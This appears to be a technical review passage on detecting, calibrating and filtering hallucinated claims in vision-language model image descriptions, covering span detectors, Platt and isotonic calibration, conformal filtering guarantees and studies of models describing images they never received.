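The data are the 20,000 labelled responses from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in English, French, Italian and Chinese. People wrote 1,600 of them with deliberate errors, and five vision-language models wrote the rest. The images and questions were meant to provoke mistakes, for example by showing a three-legged cat or asking about something that isn't in the image. According to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), 74.7% of the English training responses contain at least one marked error, and 84.5% of the marked passages are inventions or mischaracterisations. A detector that does well on this data has therefore been trained on few miscounts and misread labels, and on far more errors than ordinary descriptions of kitchens would contain.

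One of the official measures is intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators marked "pears" and the system marked "can of pears", IoU is 5/12, or 0.42. Another is the rank correlation between the system's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character. The best systems averaged 0.51 on IoU and 0.58 on correlation across the four languages. The ranking was uncertain, and the team with the best mean rank in English could have placed anywhere from first to tenth on a different sample of test responses.

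These averages also include easy points, because a system gets a full score for marking nothing in a response without errors. Between 15.5% and 25.5% of test responses had no errors, depending on the language, but systems marked nothing in 30.7% to 46.0% of responses, so they often missed every error in a response. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't assess this directly.

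*SpanCalib-VLM* (Abebe and Moslem, 2026) combined two kinds of detector for the competition. The generative detector is a small vision-language model, Qwen3.5-4B, trained to list false passages. The tagger is a text model that also receives image information from SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, and estimates the probability that each token is wrong. The table shows their results on 379 English validation responses.

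| Detector | Correlation with annotators | IoU on responses with errors | Error-free responses left unmarked | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tagger, text only | 0.368 | 0.115 | 90.1% | 56.4% |
| Tagger, text and image | 0.369 | 0.155 | 90.3% | 58.0% |
| Generative detector | 0.285 | 0.182 | 88.5% | 68.2% |
| Both combined | 0.413 | 0.196 | 91.3% | 70.7% |

The generative detector finds more errors than the tagger. Judging from the combined system's scores, about 27% of these responses had no errors. If detection accuracy is the share of responses correctly classified as faulty or error-free, the generative detector flagged about 61% of the faulty responses and the tagger about 46%. A program that labeled every response faulty would have been 73% accurate, higher than any of the four.

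The table supports the conclusion that the tagger's scores follow the annotators' level of agreement more closely than the generative detector's do. Abebe and Moslem go further and describe the tagger as better calibrated and the generative detector as overconfident. Their evidence is the tagger's higher correlation with the annotators, but correlation, like AUROC, doesn't measure calibration.

The tagger also makes little use of the image. Without SigLIP, its correlation was almost the same, so it must have learned mainly which kinds of phrase tend to be wrong. Abebe and Moslem report that it sometimes flags elaborate but correct descriptions, idioms and rare details. The version of SigLIP they used reduces each photograph to 224 × 224 pixels, so lettering 40 pixels high in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shrinks to about 2 pixels, too small to read.

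The combined system gives each character a score of 0.55 times the tagger's probability, plus 0.45 if the generative detector marked it. The paper reports the same results for any cut-off from 0.25 to 0.40. A character that the generative detector marks always scores at least 0.45, so the tagger can mark more characters but can't remove the generative detector's marks. The combined system should therefore leave no more error-free responses unmarked than the generative detector does alone, but the paper reports 91.3% for the combined system and 88.5% for the generative detector. An undescribed step or figures from different runs might explain this.

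The combined system's overall IoU was 0.255 on the official English test, down from 0.391 on the validation responses. More than half of the drop probably comes from the smaller share of error-free responses, which was 15% in the test and 27% in validation. The baseline Abebe and Moslem compare it with scored 0.155 on every measure, the same score a program would get by marking nothing.

Many teams built their detectors on Qwen models, and a Qwen model also wrote some of the responses. These detectors may misread an image in the same way as the model that described it, and so miss the error.

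### Costs and blind spots

The table shows each check applied to the eleven claims in the kitchen description, assuming 25 new descriptions, five wordings per question and two additional models. The times are those Abebe and Moslem reported for one response on a data-centre graphics card. Claims with several parts still need to be split before they are checked.

| Check | Cost | Errors it can't reliably catch |
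| --- | --- | --- |
| New descriptions from the same model | 25 descriptions and 275 comparisons with claims | Mistakes the model makes nearly every time, and false details that the new descriptions don't mention |
| Reworded questions to the same model | 55 short answers, plus a text model to split, reword and rewrite | Anything the image encoder misreads, including small text |
| Two models from other families | 22 short answers and access to both models | Errors that all the models share, such as a label hidden by glare |
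| CLIP similarity | One pass for the image and a short one for each claim | Wrong counts, positions and small text |
| Object detector | Up to one run for each of four objects | Wrong contents, states and text, and missing objects for which it still returns a box |
| Trained tagger | 0.19 seconds, after training on 13,594 labelled responses | Errors that sound plausible, and everything after the first 512 tokens of request and response |
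| Trained generative detector | 0.85 seconds, or 23 seconds with written reasoning, after the same training | Misreadings it shares with the describing model, and kinds of error that are rare in its training data |

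## Correcting the scores and setting a threshold

A claim with a raw score of 0.9 may have a 90% chance of being true, or only a 60% chance. Developers can use a calibration set of labelled claims to turn raw scores into probabilities, so that a reader knows how far to trust each claim. They can also use the set to choose a threshold and withhold every claim that scores below it.

### From raw scores to probabilities

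Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, the temperature T. It converts a score s into log-odds, divides them by T and converts the result back:

corrected score = σ( log(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ T ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which reduces overconfidence. But a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a model whose claims are true only 40% of the time when it scores them 0.9.

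Platt scaling can, because it has a second number that shifts all the scores up or down:

corrected score = σ(a × s + b)

For both methods, a program picks the numbers that make the labels in the calibration set most probable.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability that a claim is true. It starts with the share of true claims at each score. Wherever that share falls as the score rises, the method averages the neighbouring values until the share no longer falls.

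The table applies all three to an invented calibration set of 40 claims, ten at each score.

| Raw score | Share true | Temperature (T = 2.6) | Platt (a = 4.7, b = −3.2) | Isotonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

Isotonic regression matches these labels most closely, but that isn't necessarily an advantage. With ten claims per score, each share has a standard error of about 0.15, so the dip at 0.8 may be due to chance. Isotonic regression fits such chance variation more readily than the other two methods and needs more labels.

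Byun and colleagues tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on their overconfident medical models, fitting each method on one part of the data and testing it on another. For models with seven or eight billion parameters, the ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions fell from 0.419 to 0.042 with Platt scaling and to 0.035 with isotonic regression. The best prompt change lowered it only to 0.356.

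These results slightly understate the remaining error, which was about 0.10 with either method when the researchers used groups with equal numbers of answers. The corrected scores of a model that discriminates poorly lie close together, so most probably fall into one or two of ECE's equal-width groups, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. Noise in the small groups may also explain some of the difference.

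### Why the ranking stays the same

None of the three methods can reverse the order of two claims. Suppose the model gives the false claim "the can holds pears" a score of 0.9 and the true claim "one of the burners is on" a score of 0.6. The Platt correction from the table changes these scores to 0.74 and 0.41. The new scores are better calibrated, but the false claim still has the higher one, so any threshold that keeps the true claim also keeps the false one.

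A correction of this kind therefore helps a reader who sees the scores, but it doesn't improve a filter. Withholding claims with a corrected score below 0.52 removes the same claims as withholding those with a raw score below 0.7. In the medical study, Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression changed it slightly, for example from 0.551 to 0.556, because it maps some different scores to the same value.

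Developers can get around part of this limit by fitting a separate correction for each kind of claim. If claims about printed text are true 50% of the time at a score of 0.9, and claims about burners are true 70% of the time at 0.6, separate corrections rank the claim about the burner above the claim about the pears. The order of claims within each kind stays the same unless the correction also uses information that the original score lacks.

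### Adding a hallucination signal

Byun and colleagues added such information in a method they call hallucination-aware calibration. It uses an existing hallucination score, VASE, which is based on ten answers to the question with the original image and ten with a slightly altered copy. The method groups the answers by meaning, contrasts the two sets and computes an entropy. A high value suggests that the image doesn't support the answer. A version of Platt scaling with two inputs then combines the confidence c with the hallucination score h:

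corrected score = σ(a × c + b × h + d)

Suppose the fitted values are a = 3, b = −2 and d = −0.5. A false answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a hallucination score of 0.9 gets a corrected score of 0.63. A true answer with a confidence of 0.70 and a hallucination score of 0.1 gets 0.80, so the true answer now ranks higher.

The table shows AUROC with ordinary Platt scaling and with the added signal. "Sampled" confidence comes from how often repeated answers agree. Closed questions offer fixed answers such as yes and no.

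| Model | Open, sampled | Open, stated | Closed, sampled | Closed, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.643 → 0.750 | 0.710 → 0.771 | 0.551 → 0.639 | 0.600 → 0.608 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.764 → 0.789 | 0.614 → 0.742 | 0.663 → 0.677 | 0.522 → 0.545 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.706 → 0.725 | 0.603 → 0.703 | 0.598 → 0.597 | 0.558 → 0.547 |

AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all eight models, and by 7.3 points on open questions. Calibration error was about as low as with ordinary Platt scaling. The gain was small or absent on many closed questions, where VASE correlates only weakly with correctness. For these, the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" was a better second signal.

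Most of the method's benefit came with 10 to 25 labelled examples, and using more than 200 added little. The method needs 20 extra answers per question, which would mean 220 for the eleven claims in the kitchen description. Byun and colleagues tested it on answers to medical questions, so the size of the gain for claims from descriptions is unknown. If the model misread a label in the image the same way every time, the misreading would get a low hallucination score.

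### How ConfLVLM sets its threshold

With calibrated scores, a developer could keep only the claims with a probability above 0.9 and expect fewer than 10% of them to be false. But the correction is an estimate from a limited sample. A threshold that a developer picks because it did well on the calibration set will usually do a little worse on new images.

Conformal methods allow for this, and they work with any score, calibrated or not. ConfLVLM, the filter that Li and colleagues built for image descriptions, adapts a method that Mohri and Hashimoto designed for text models. It has five steps:

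1. Sample: the vision-language model writes a description.
2. Split: a language model breaks it into claims.
3. Score: a program scores each claim against the image.
4. Filter: the program keeps only the claims that score above a threshold.
5. Merge: a language model combines the remaining claims into a new text.

To set the threshold, the program first gives each calibration image a score of its own. This image score is the lowest threshold at which the filtered description would have been acceptable. If no errors are acceptable, it equals the score of the highest-scoring false claim, because the filter has to remove that claim. With n calibration images and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest image score, where

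k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose there are nine calibration images and the allowed error rate is 20%. The image scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.00, 0.31, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.93. The first is 0 because that description had no false claims. k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.82.

The woman in the kitchen takes her photograph. The claims about the kettle, its colour, the mugs, their number, the open can and the presence of a burner all score above 0.82. "The can holds pears" scores 0.79, "the burner is on" scores 0.60, and the two claims about positions score about 0.7. She hears, "There is a red kettle, two mugs, an open can and a burner." Filtering out the claim about pears spares her an error if the can holds peaches, but she also gets no warning that the burner may be on.

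This works because, if her photograph comes from the same source as the nine calibration images, its image score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked together. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case every false claim in the description scores 0.82 or less and the filter removes it. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the filter would have to remove far more true claims to reach it.

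A lower allowed error rate requires a larger calibration set. With nine images and an allowed rate of 5%, k is 10, but there is no tenth image score, so the system has to withhold everything. A rate of 5% requires at least 19 images, and a rate of 1% requires at least 99.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. An unlucky choice of nine images may set the threshold too low for all later photographs. The true success rate is below 60% if at least eight of the nine images fall among the easiest 60%, which has a probability of 9 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4 + 0.6⁹, or 7%. With 400 images, the true rate is nearly always within about five percentage points of the target. When Li and colleagues varied the calibration set from 50 to 400 images, the success rate stayed on target on average and varied less with larger sets.

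The proof covers the claims that pass the filter, not the merged text. Li and colleagues instruct the merging model to reuse the original words and add no claims, but if it turns "an open can" into "an open can of fruit", the guarantee doesn't cover "of fruit".

Filtering claims one by one can also leave a set that makes no sense, for example if the filter keeps "the kettle is red" but removes "there is a kettle". For text models, *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) addresses this by mapping which claims depend on each other and applying the guarantee to coherent sets of claims. The method assumes that the true dependencies are known, which is often unrealistic for chains of reasoning but more realistic for a colour and the object that has it.

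### Results in scenes, radiology and documents

Li and colleagues used 500 everyday photographs from MS-COCO, each with more than three objects. They set the threshold on 400 of them, tested it on the other 100, and repeated this for 50 random splits. They also tested 500 chest X-rays from different patients and 500 scanned invoices. Eight models made over 81,000 claims in total.

The table shows the results for everyday scenes with an allowed error rate of 10%, no acceptable errors, and CLIP as the score. The last two columns come from Atabuzzaman and colleagues, except for GPT-4o-mini's 5%, which follows from its recall and F1 score.

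| Model | Descriptions with an error | False claims removed | Removed claims that were false | Descriptions withheld entirely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% → 10.2% | 95.3% | 34% | 57% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% → 9.4% | 94.5% | 25% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 | 79.3% → 10.5% | 93.6% | 16% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% → 9.7% | 85.0% | 5% | not given |

ConfLVLM met its target for every model, but it counts an empty description as a success. For LLaVA-1.5, 57% of descriptions were empty and 10.2% contained an error. A user would have received only the 43% that were not empty, and 24% of those (10.2 ÷ 43) contained an error. The same calculation gives 27% for Phi-3.5-vision and 21% for Llama 3.2. Someone who reads "10% error rate" and then hears a description would probably expect a much lower risk of error than this.

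Li and colleagues show the share of claims removed only in graphs, but one can estimate it from their comparison with random deletion. Claims deleted at random are false as often as claims in general, so the random deletion results imply that about 33% of LLaVA-1.5's claims were false. If the filter removed 95.3% of the false claims, and 34.3% of the claims it removed were false, it removed roughly 0.953 × 0.33 ÷ 0.343 = 92% of all claims. The same calculation gives about 93% for Phi-3.5-vision and Llama 3.2, and 84% for GPT-4o-mini.

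If the estimate is right and about a third of the claims were false, the 87.8% can only be the share of responses with errors, as the body of the paper describes it. The abstract of the version published in November 2025 still calls it an error rate of claims.

The comparison with random deletion also makes the filter look better than it is. Li and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.504 for finding LLaVA-1.5's false claims, compared with 0.158 for random deletion, but the random method deleted only 10% of the claims, while the filter deleted 92%. Deleting 92% at random would give an F1 of about 0.49. It would also leave about 8% of the false claims in place, whereas the filter left 4.7%. CLIP's scores therefore helped, but most of the reduction in false claims came from deleting nearly all the claims.

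Developers can keep more text by tolerating small errors. ConfLVLM gives 3 penalty points for an object error and 1 for any other error, so an allowance of 2 points permits two wrong colours but no invented object. With an allowance of 3, half of Llama 3.2's descriptions had at least four claims after filtering, whereas three quarters had at least ten before it. When the target was for at most 30% of descriptions to exceed an allowance of 2, GPT-4o-mini met it without filtering, although 49.3% of its descriptions contained an error. Even an allowance of 1 could let through a description that calls a can of peaches "pears".

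On X-rays and invoices, ConfLVLM again met its targets, but it removed most of the claims to do so. For MAIRA-2, a radiology model from Microsoft, the graph's axis for the share of claims removed starts at 87.5%, even though the graph includes targets that require only 60% of reports to be free of errors. For invoices, with an allowance of 1, the axis starts at 80%. Raising the allowance for MAIRA-2 from 0 to 3 cut the number of empty reports by more than half, but 3 points is also the penalty for a claim that directly contradicts the radiologist. Some of the removal in radiology may come from the labels, which count a finding as false if the radiologist's report doesn't mention it.

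### Limiting the share of false claims

ConfLVLM counts a description as a failure whether one or ten of its twenty claims are false. IntroConformal, the method by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, instead limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. An average limit suits a librarian with thousands of captions better than someone with a peach allergy, who could be harmed by a single false claim.

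For each possible threshold, the program filters all n calibration descriptions, computes the share of false claims in each and averages the shares. An empty description counts as 0. It then adds a safety margin, because the average on new images may be higher:

upper limit = observed average + √( ln(1/δ) ÷ (2n) )

Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With n = 400 and δ = 0.1, the margin is √(2.303 ÷ 800) = 0.054, so a threshold passes a 10% test if the observed average is 4.6% or less. The program chooses the lowest threshold that passes.

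This margin is large enough for one threshold chosen in advance. When the program tries many, some may pass by luck. With 400 prompts and at most 50 claims each, there can be 400 × 50 = 20,000 different scores and as many candidate thresholds. To be 90% sure that all the limits hold at once, each one may fail with a probability of only 0.1 ÷ 20,000, and the margin becomes

√( ln(20,000 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 800 ) = √(12.21 ÷ 800) = 0.124

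The difference between the two margins is 0.07. The nominal 10% is therefore a guarantee of 17%.

A true guarantee of 10% would have been impossible with these numbers, since the margin alone is 12.4%. Reaching 10% would take more than 600 calibration images even if the filter let no false claims through. Testing fewer candidate thresholds would reduce the margin without more images, and with 20 instead of 20,000, the nominal 10% would become 12.8%. The candidates should also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data, as *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. Atabuzzaman and colleagues take their candidates from the calibration scores, so their correction doesn't strictly prove the 17% guarantee.

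With the probability of "Yes" as the score, the average share of false claims on new everyday scenes was between 3.6% and 6.5% for all five models, well below the limit. The method withheld 25% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions entirely, 23% of Phi-3.5-vision's, 13% of Llama 3.2's and none from the two Qwen models. It withheld more on other kinds of images, including 78% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of birds, dogs and cars, and 53% of Phi-3.5-vision's descriptions of invoices.

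The two methods offer different guarantees, so these figures are not directly comparable with ConfLVLM's, although they look much better. The results table lists ConfLVLM's 10.2% for LLaVA-1.5 next to IntroConformal's 5.4%, but the first is the share of descriptions with any error and the second is an average share of false claims. IntroConformal's guarantee is looser, so it can keep more descriptions. The choice of score also matters, since IntroConformal withheld 74% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions when it used token probabilities under the same guarantee.

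Small calibration sets make the safety margin large. With 100 images and δ = 0.1, the margin for a single threshold is 10.7%, so no threshold can pass a 10% test and the system must withhold everything. Passing requires at least 116 images. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that the share of empty descriptions fell sharply between 100 and 200 images and then levelled off.

### Taking a closer look

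A strict limit on false claims can remove most of the true ones, even when the claims are simple ones about objects. Xu and colleagues scored 1,440 such claims, half of them false, by how much the image raised each claim's probability for LLaVA-1.5. To keep false claims at 5% of those asserted, a filter using these scores had to withhold 82% of all claims, and it kept only about a third of the true ones.

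Instead of withholding a claim with a borderline score, their program zooms in on five parts of the photograph and scores the claim on each. It uses the highest score, so a claim about a small mug can still score well if the model overlooked the mug in the full image.

A second look can only raise a score, and it sometimes raises the score of a false claim. When the researchers kept the threshold they had set on the original scores, the error rate exceeded its target in all 300 random splits of the data. The threshold has to be set on scores that include the extra looks, and any other change to the scoring procedure also requires a new threshold.

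Xu and colleagues used an exact binomial limit and tested only 17 thresholds, or 119 combinations when they also chose which scores counted as borderline. They used one claim per image, since claims about the same image aren't independent. With 17 thresholds and δ = 0.1, a threshold can pass a test for an error rate of at most 10% if at least 49 calibration claims score above it and none is false.

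They also tested claims from LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions, with one object from each of 1,563 images. Of these claims, 20.6% were false.

| Guaranteed limit on false claims | Claims kept without extra looks | Claims kept with extra looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 24% | 34% |
| 20% | 75% | 74% |

At the 10% limit, extra looks helped, but two thirds of the claims were still lost. At 20% there was little to gain, because the unfiltered claims almost met the limit. A looser version of the method, which skips the correction for trying many thresholds, kept 67% of the claims at the 10% limit but exceeded it in 17% of the splits. The test covers only object names from MS-COCO's list, so it doesn't show whether zooming in would help with the label on a can.

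### What the guarantee covers

All of these guarantees are averages over images like those in the calibration set, which *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calls "marginal coverage". Suppose 80% of the calibration photographs are well lit and 20% are dim, and that with a single threshold, 4% of descriptions of well-lit photographs and 34% of descriptions of dim ones contain an error. The overall rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 34% = 10%. The system therefore meets a 10% limit on errors, but someone who lives in a dim flat gets a wrong description about one time in three.

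"True" also means only that the labeller marked a claim as true, and labellers make mistakes. Because an empty description counts as a success, a system that returns only empty descriptions satisfies every guarantee in this section. A developer who reports an error rate should also report the share of empty descriptions, the share of true claims removed, and the error rate among non-empty descriptions.

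### When the images change

The rank argument for ConfLVLM fails when new images come from a different source, because a new image is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order. In the example with dim photographs, suppose the app becomes popular with people who often use it at night, and the share of dim photographs rises from 20% to 60%. The error rate becomes 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 34% = 22%, although the model and the threshold haven't changed. A threshold set using MS-COCO photographs may fail in the same way on blurred pictures taken by people who can't see what is in the frame.

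One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group of images. The dim photographs would then get a higher threshold and lose more claims, but their error rate would also be at most 10%. Li and colleagues suggest such guarantees for groups of patients but don't test them. Each group needs its own calibration images, and the system must tell which group a new image belongs to. A group threshold also can't make up for poor scores. In the brain-scan test by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, no threshold kept errors at or below 5% on slices from glioma patients, so a guarantee for that group would have required sending every slice to a clinician.

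For gradual changes, Li and colleagues suggest renewing the calibration set from time to time or giving older images less weight. For larger changes, they suggest a separate program that detects unfamiliar images. They don't test these remedies either, and a detector of unfamiliar images also makes errors.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that recalibration is also necessary after further training or when an online service switches to a new version of the model. Developers can reuse the calibration images, but the new model will describe them differently, so someone has to label the new claims. Deliberately altered images can also raise the model's probability of "Yes" for false claims.

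Developers can detect many of these failures by labelling a random sample of recent descriptions. If the error rate has risen from 10% to 22%, a sample of 100 will contain about 22 descriptions with errors. At the old rate, only about one sample in 500 would contain 20 or more. The sample also needs enough images from each important group, because five dim photographs among 100 would be too few to estimate the error rate at night.

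## Testing whether a description depends on the image

Most kitchens have a kettle, so a model that never received the woman's photograph could still write "there is a kettle" and be right. A labeller would mark the claim true, which would lower the model's error rate even though it hadn't used the image. There are four ways to test whether a description depends on the image.

| Test | Response of a model that uses the image | What a failure suggests |
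| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the photograph | It reports that there is no image | It may invent a description when an upload fails |
| Swap it for a photograph of another kitchen | It describes the other kitchen | Its claims come from the request or from general knowledge of kitchens |
| Replace the canned pears with canned peaches | Only the claim about the fruit changes | That claim doesn't come from the label |
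| Blur the label until people can't read it | It stops naming the fruit | It guesses the fruit from context |

### Descriptions of absent images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images they had not given them. They call a confident description of such an image a "mirage". Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories. Five categories are medical (brain MRI, chest X-rays, skin, pathology slides and retinas). The others are birds, plants, cell microscopy, handwriting, licence plates, newspapers, crowds, indoor scenes, traffic, astronomy, chemistry, circuits, architecture, satellite images and art styles.

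The researchers sent each question as plain text without further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and any answer that did neither counted as a mirage. Averaged over the categories, the newer frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common evaluation prompt with an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

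The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The exact rates depend on the judge. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with those of a similar judge, which had the same instructions but used a smaller model. The judge flagged 96.1% of the mirages, but only 48.3% of the answers it flagged were mirages, so it counted about twice as many as people did. Some of the flagged answers correctly described a wrong image. This can't happen when there is no image, so the Phantom-0 rates are probably less inflated.

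Mirages were less common in the developers' own chat apps than through the models' programming interfaces, which suggests that the apps have some safeguard. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of the difference. An app that adds such a line automatically could therefore disable the safeguard when an upload fails.

Asadi and colleagues also tested which diagnoses a model invents. Without supplying any images, they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology image and skin mole, 200 times each. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall. They included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers, which would need urgent care.

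The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so these results don't show how often a patient would get a false diagnosis after a failed upload. They do show that the invented diagnoses lean toward disease. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model without an image answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. Since people tend to collect and ask about images that show something noteworthy, the most likely image often shows a disease.

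### Benchmark accuracy without images

Asadi and colleagues then measured how well models do on standard tests without the images. They define

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 0.75. The researchers report that, across four models and six benchmarks, models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

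The mirage score doesn't correct for guessing. One can do this by subtracting the accuracy of random guesses from both numbers:

corrected score = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

In the example, the corrected score is (60 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.67 if the questions have five options, but only (60 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 0.33 if they are yes-or-no questions. This study used only yes-or-no questions from the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, so chance accounts for much of the score on that benchmark.

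Asadi and colleagues also state that, in every case, models got more accuracy from the text alone than the images added, which would put every mirage score above 0.5. But some scores fall below 0.5 when calculated from the paper's counts of questions that three models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
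| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 |
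| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 |

The nine scores average 0.63. The counts may come from different runs than the published averages, which also cover Claude Opus 4.5 and three more benchmarks. The main finding holds either way, because all the accuracies without images are well above the 20% or 25% expected from guessing.

Models can answer questions about images they haven't seen because the text makes some answers more likely than others. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) traces the problem back about ten years and recounts that, in an early collection of questions about photographs, "tennis" was often the right answer to questions beginning "What sport is". In 2017, a model without access to the images answered 67% of yes-or-no questions and 27% of open-ended ones correctly.

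Asadi and colleagues trained a small model, a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters, to rely on such patterns. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a collection about chest X-rays, without the images. On held-out questions from the same collection, the model beat all the frontier models tested and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that a model can read X-rays. The comparison is also a poor measure of the radiologists' skill, because they hadn't studied 100,000 of the collection's questions beforehand.

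Benchmark developers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. They conclude that when the model behaves as if it had an image, it uses patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. Asking a model to guess can therefore miss questions that it would otherwise answer correctly without the image. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the instruction to guess also asked for a reason, which may have affected the answers.

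### What a high mirage score means

High accuracy without images shows that many answers can be guessed from the questions, but it doesn't show that a model ignores an image when it has one. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without images and 80 with them, so both have a mirage score of 0.75. The first uses the image for every question, while the second uses it only when the text doesn't suggest an answer. To tell them apart, one has to change the images so that the right answers change. The first model's answers will then change with the images, while the second model will repeat many of its old ones.

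The table also shows that images raised the models' accuracy by 17 to 40 percentage points, which is evidence that the models do use them. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images. Asadi told Live Science, in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate*, that the models are very good at interpreting images.

Some commentators went further than the data allow. According to The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, the images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of performance. This doesn't follow, because a model may have used the image even when it could have answered the question without it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the study as a sign that jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until entirely new techniques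 exist. But a test without images can't establish what models can do with them. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* gives a better interpretation, that the results are mainly evidence about the quality of the benchmarks.

There is still reason to suspect that models sometimes neglect the image. Ahmed and colleagues show why training may not prevent it. In standard training, the best model that ignores the image does worse than the best model that uses it by

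extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty. Suppose the image always settles whether there is a fracture. If half the training answers are "yes", ignoring the image costs 0.69 per question with natural logarithms. If 90% are "yes", it costs only 0.33. The more predictable the answers, the less a model gains in training by learning to use the image. This argument concerns ideal models, so it doesn't show how often a real one neglects the image.

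Comparing single answers with and without the image has the same problem. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. If a model correctly reports a kettle in a photograph but also invents a kettle when it has no photograph, this rule labels the correct answer mirage-like. They acknowledge that the label is only a proxy.

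They trained classifiers to predict the label from the models' internal states. On pairs of answers to nearly identical questions about the same image, a classifier given one answer at a time was right 61.2% of the time for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 50% for guessing. One that used the difference between the two answers reached 77.4%. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that the model produces some mirages by answering from the text alone and others by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They leave a causal test of this idea to future work.

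### Removing the questions that give away answers

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. The evaluator runs all the models without images, deletes every question that at least one of them answered correctly, and compares the models' performance with images on the remaining questions. The evaluator can also train a text-only model and delete the questions it can answer. The table shows the results without this optional step.

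| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean also deletes good questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, even if the text contains no clues to the answers. Adding a fourth model deletes more questions and changes every model's score, so B-Clean accuracies are only comparable within one set of models, as Asadi and colleagues point out.

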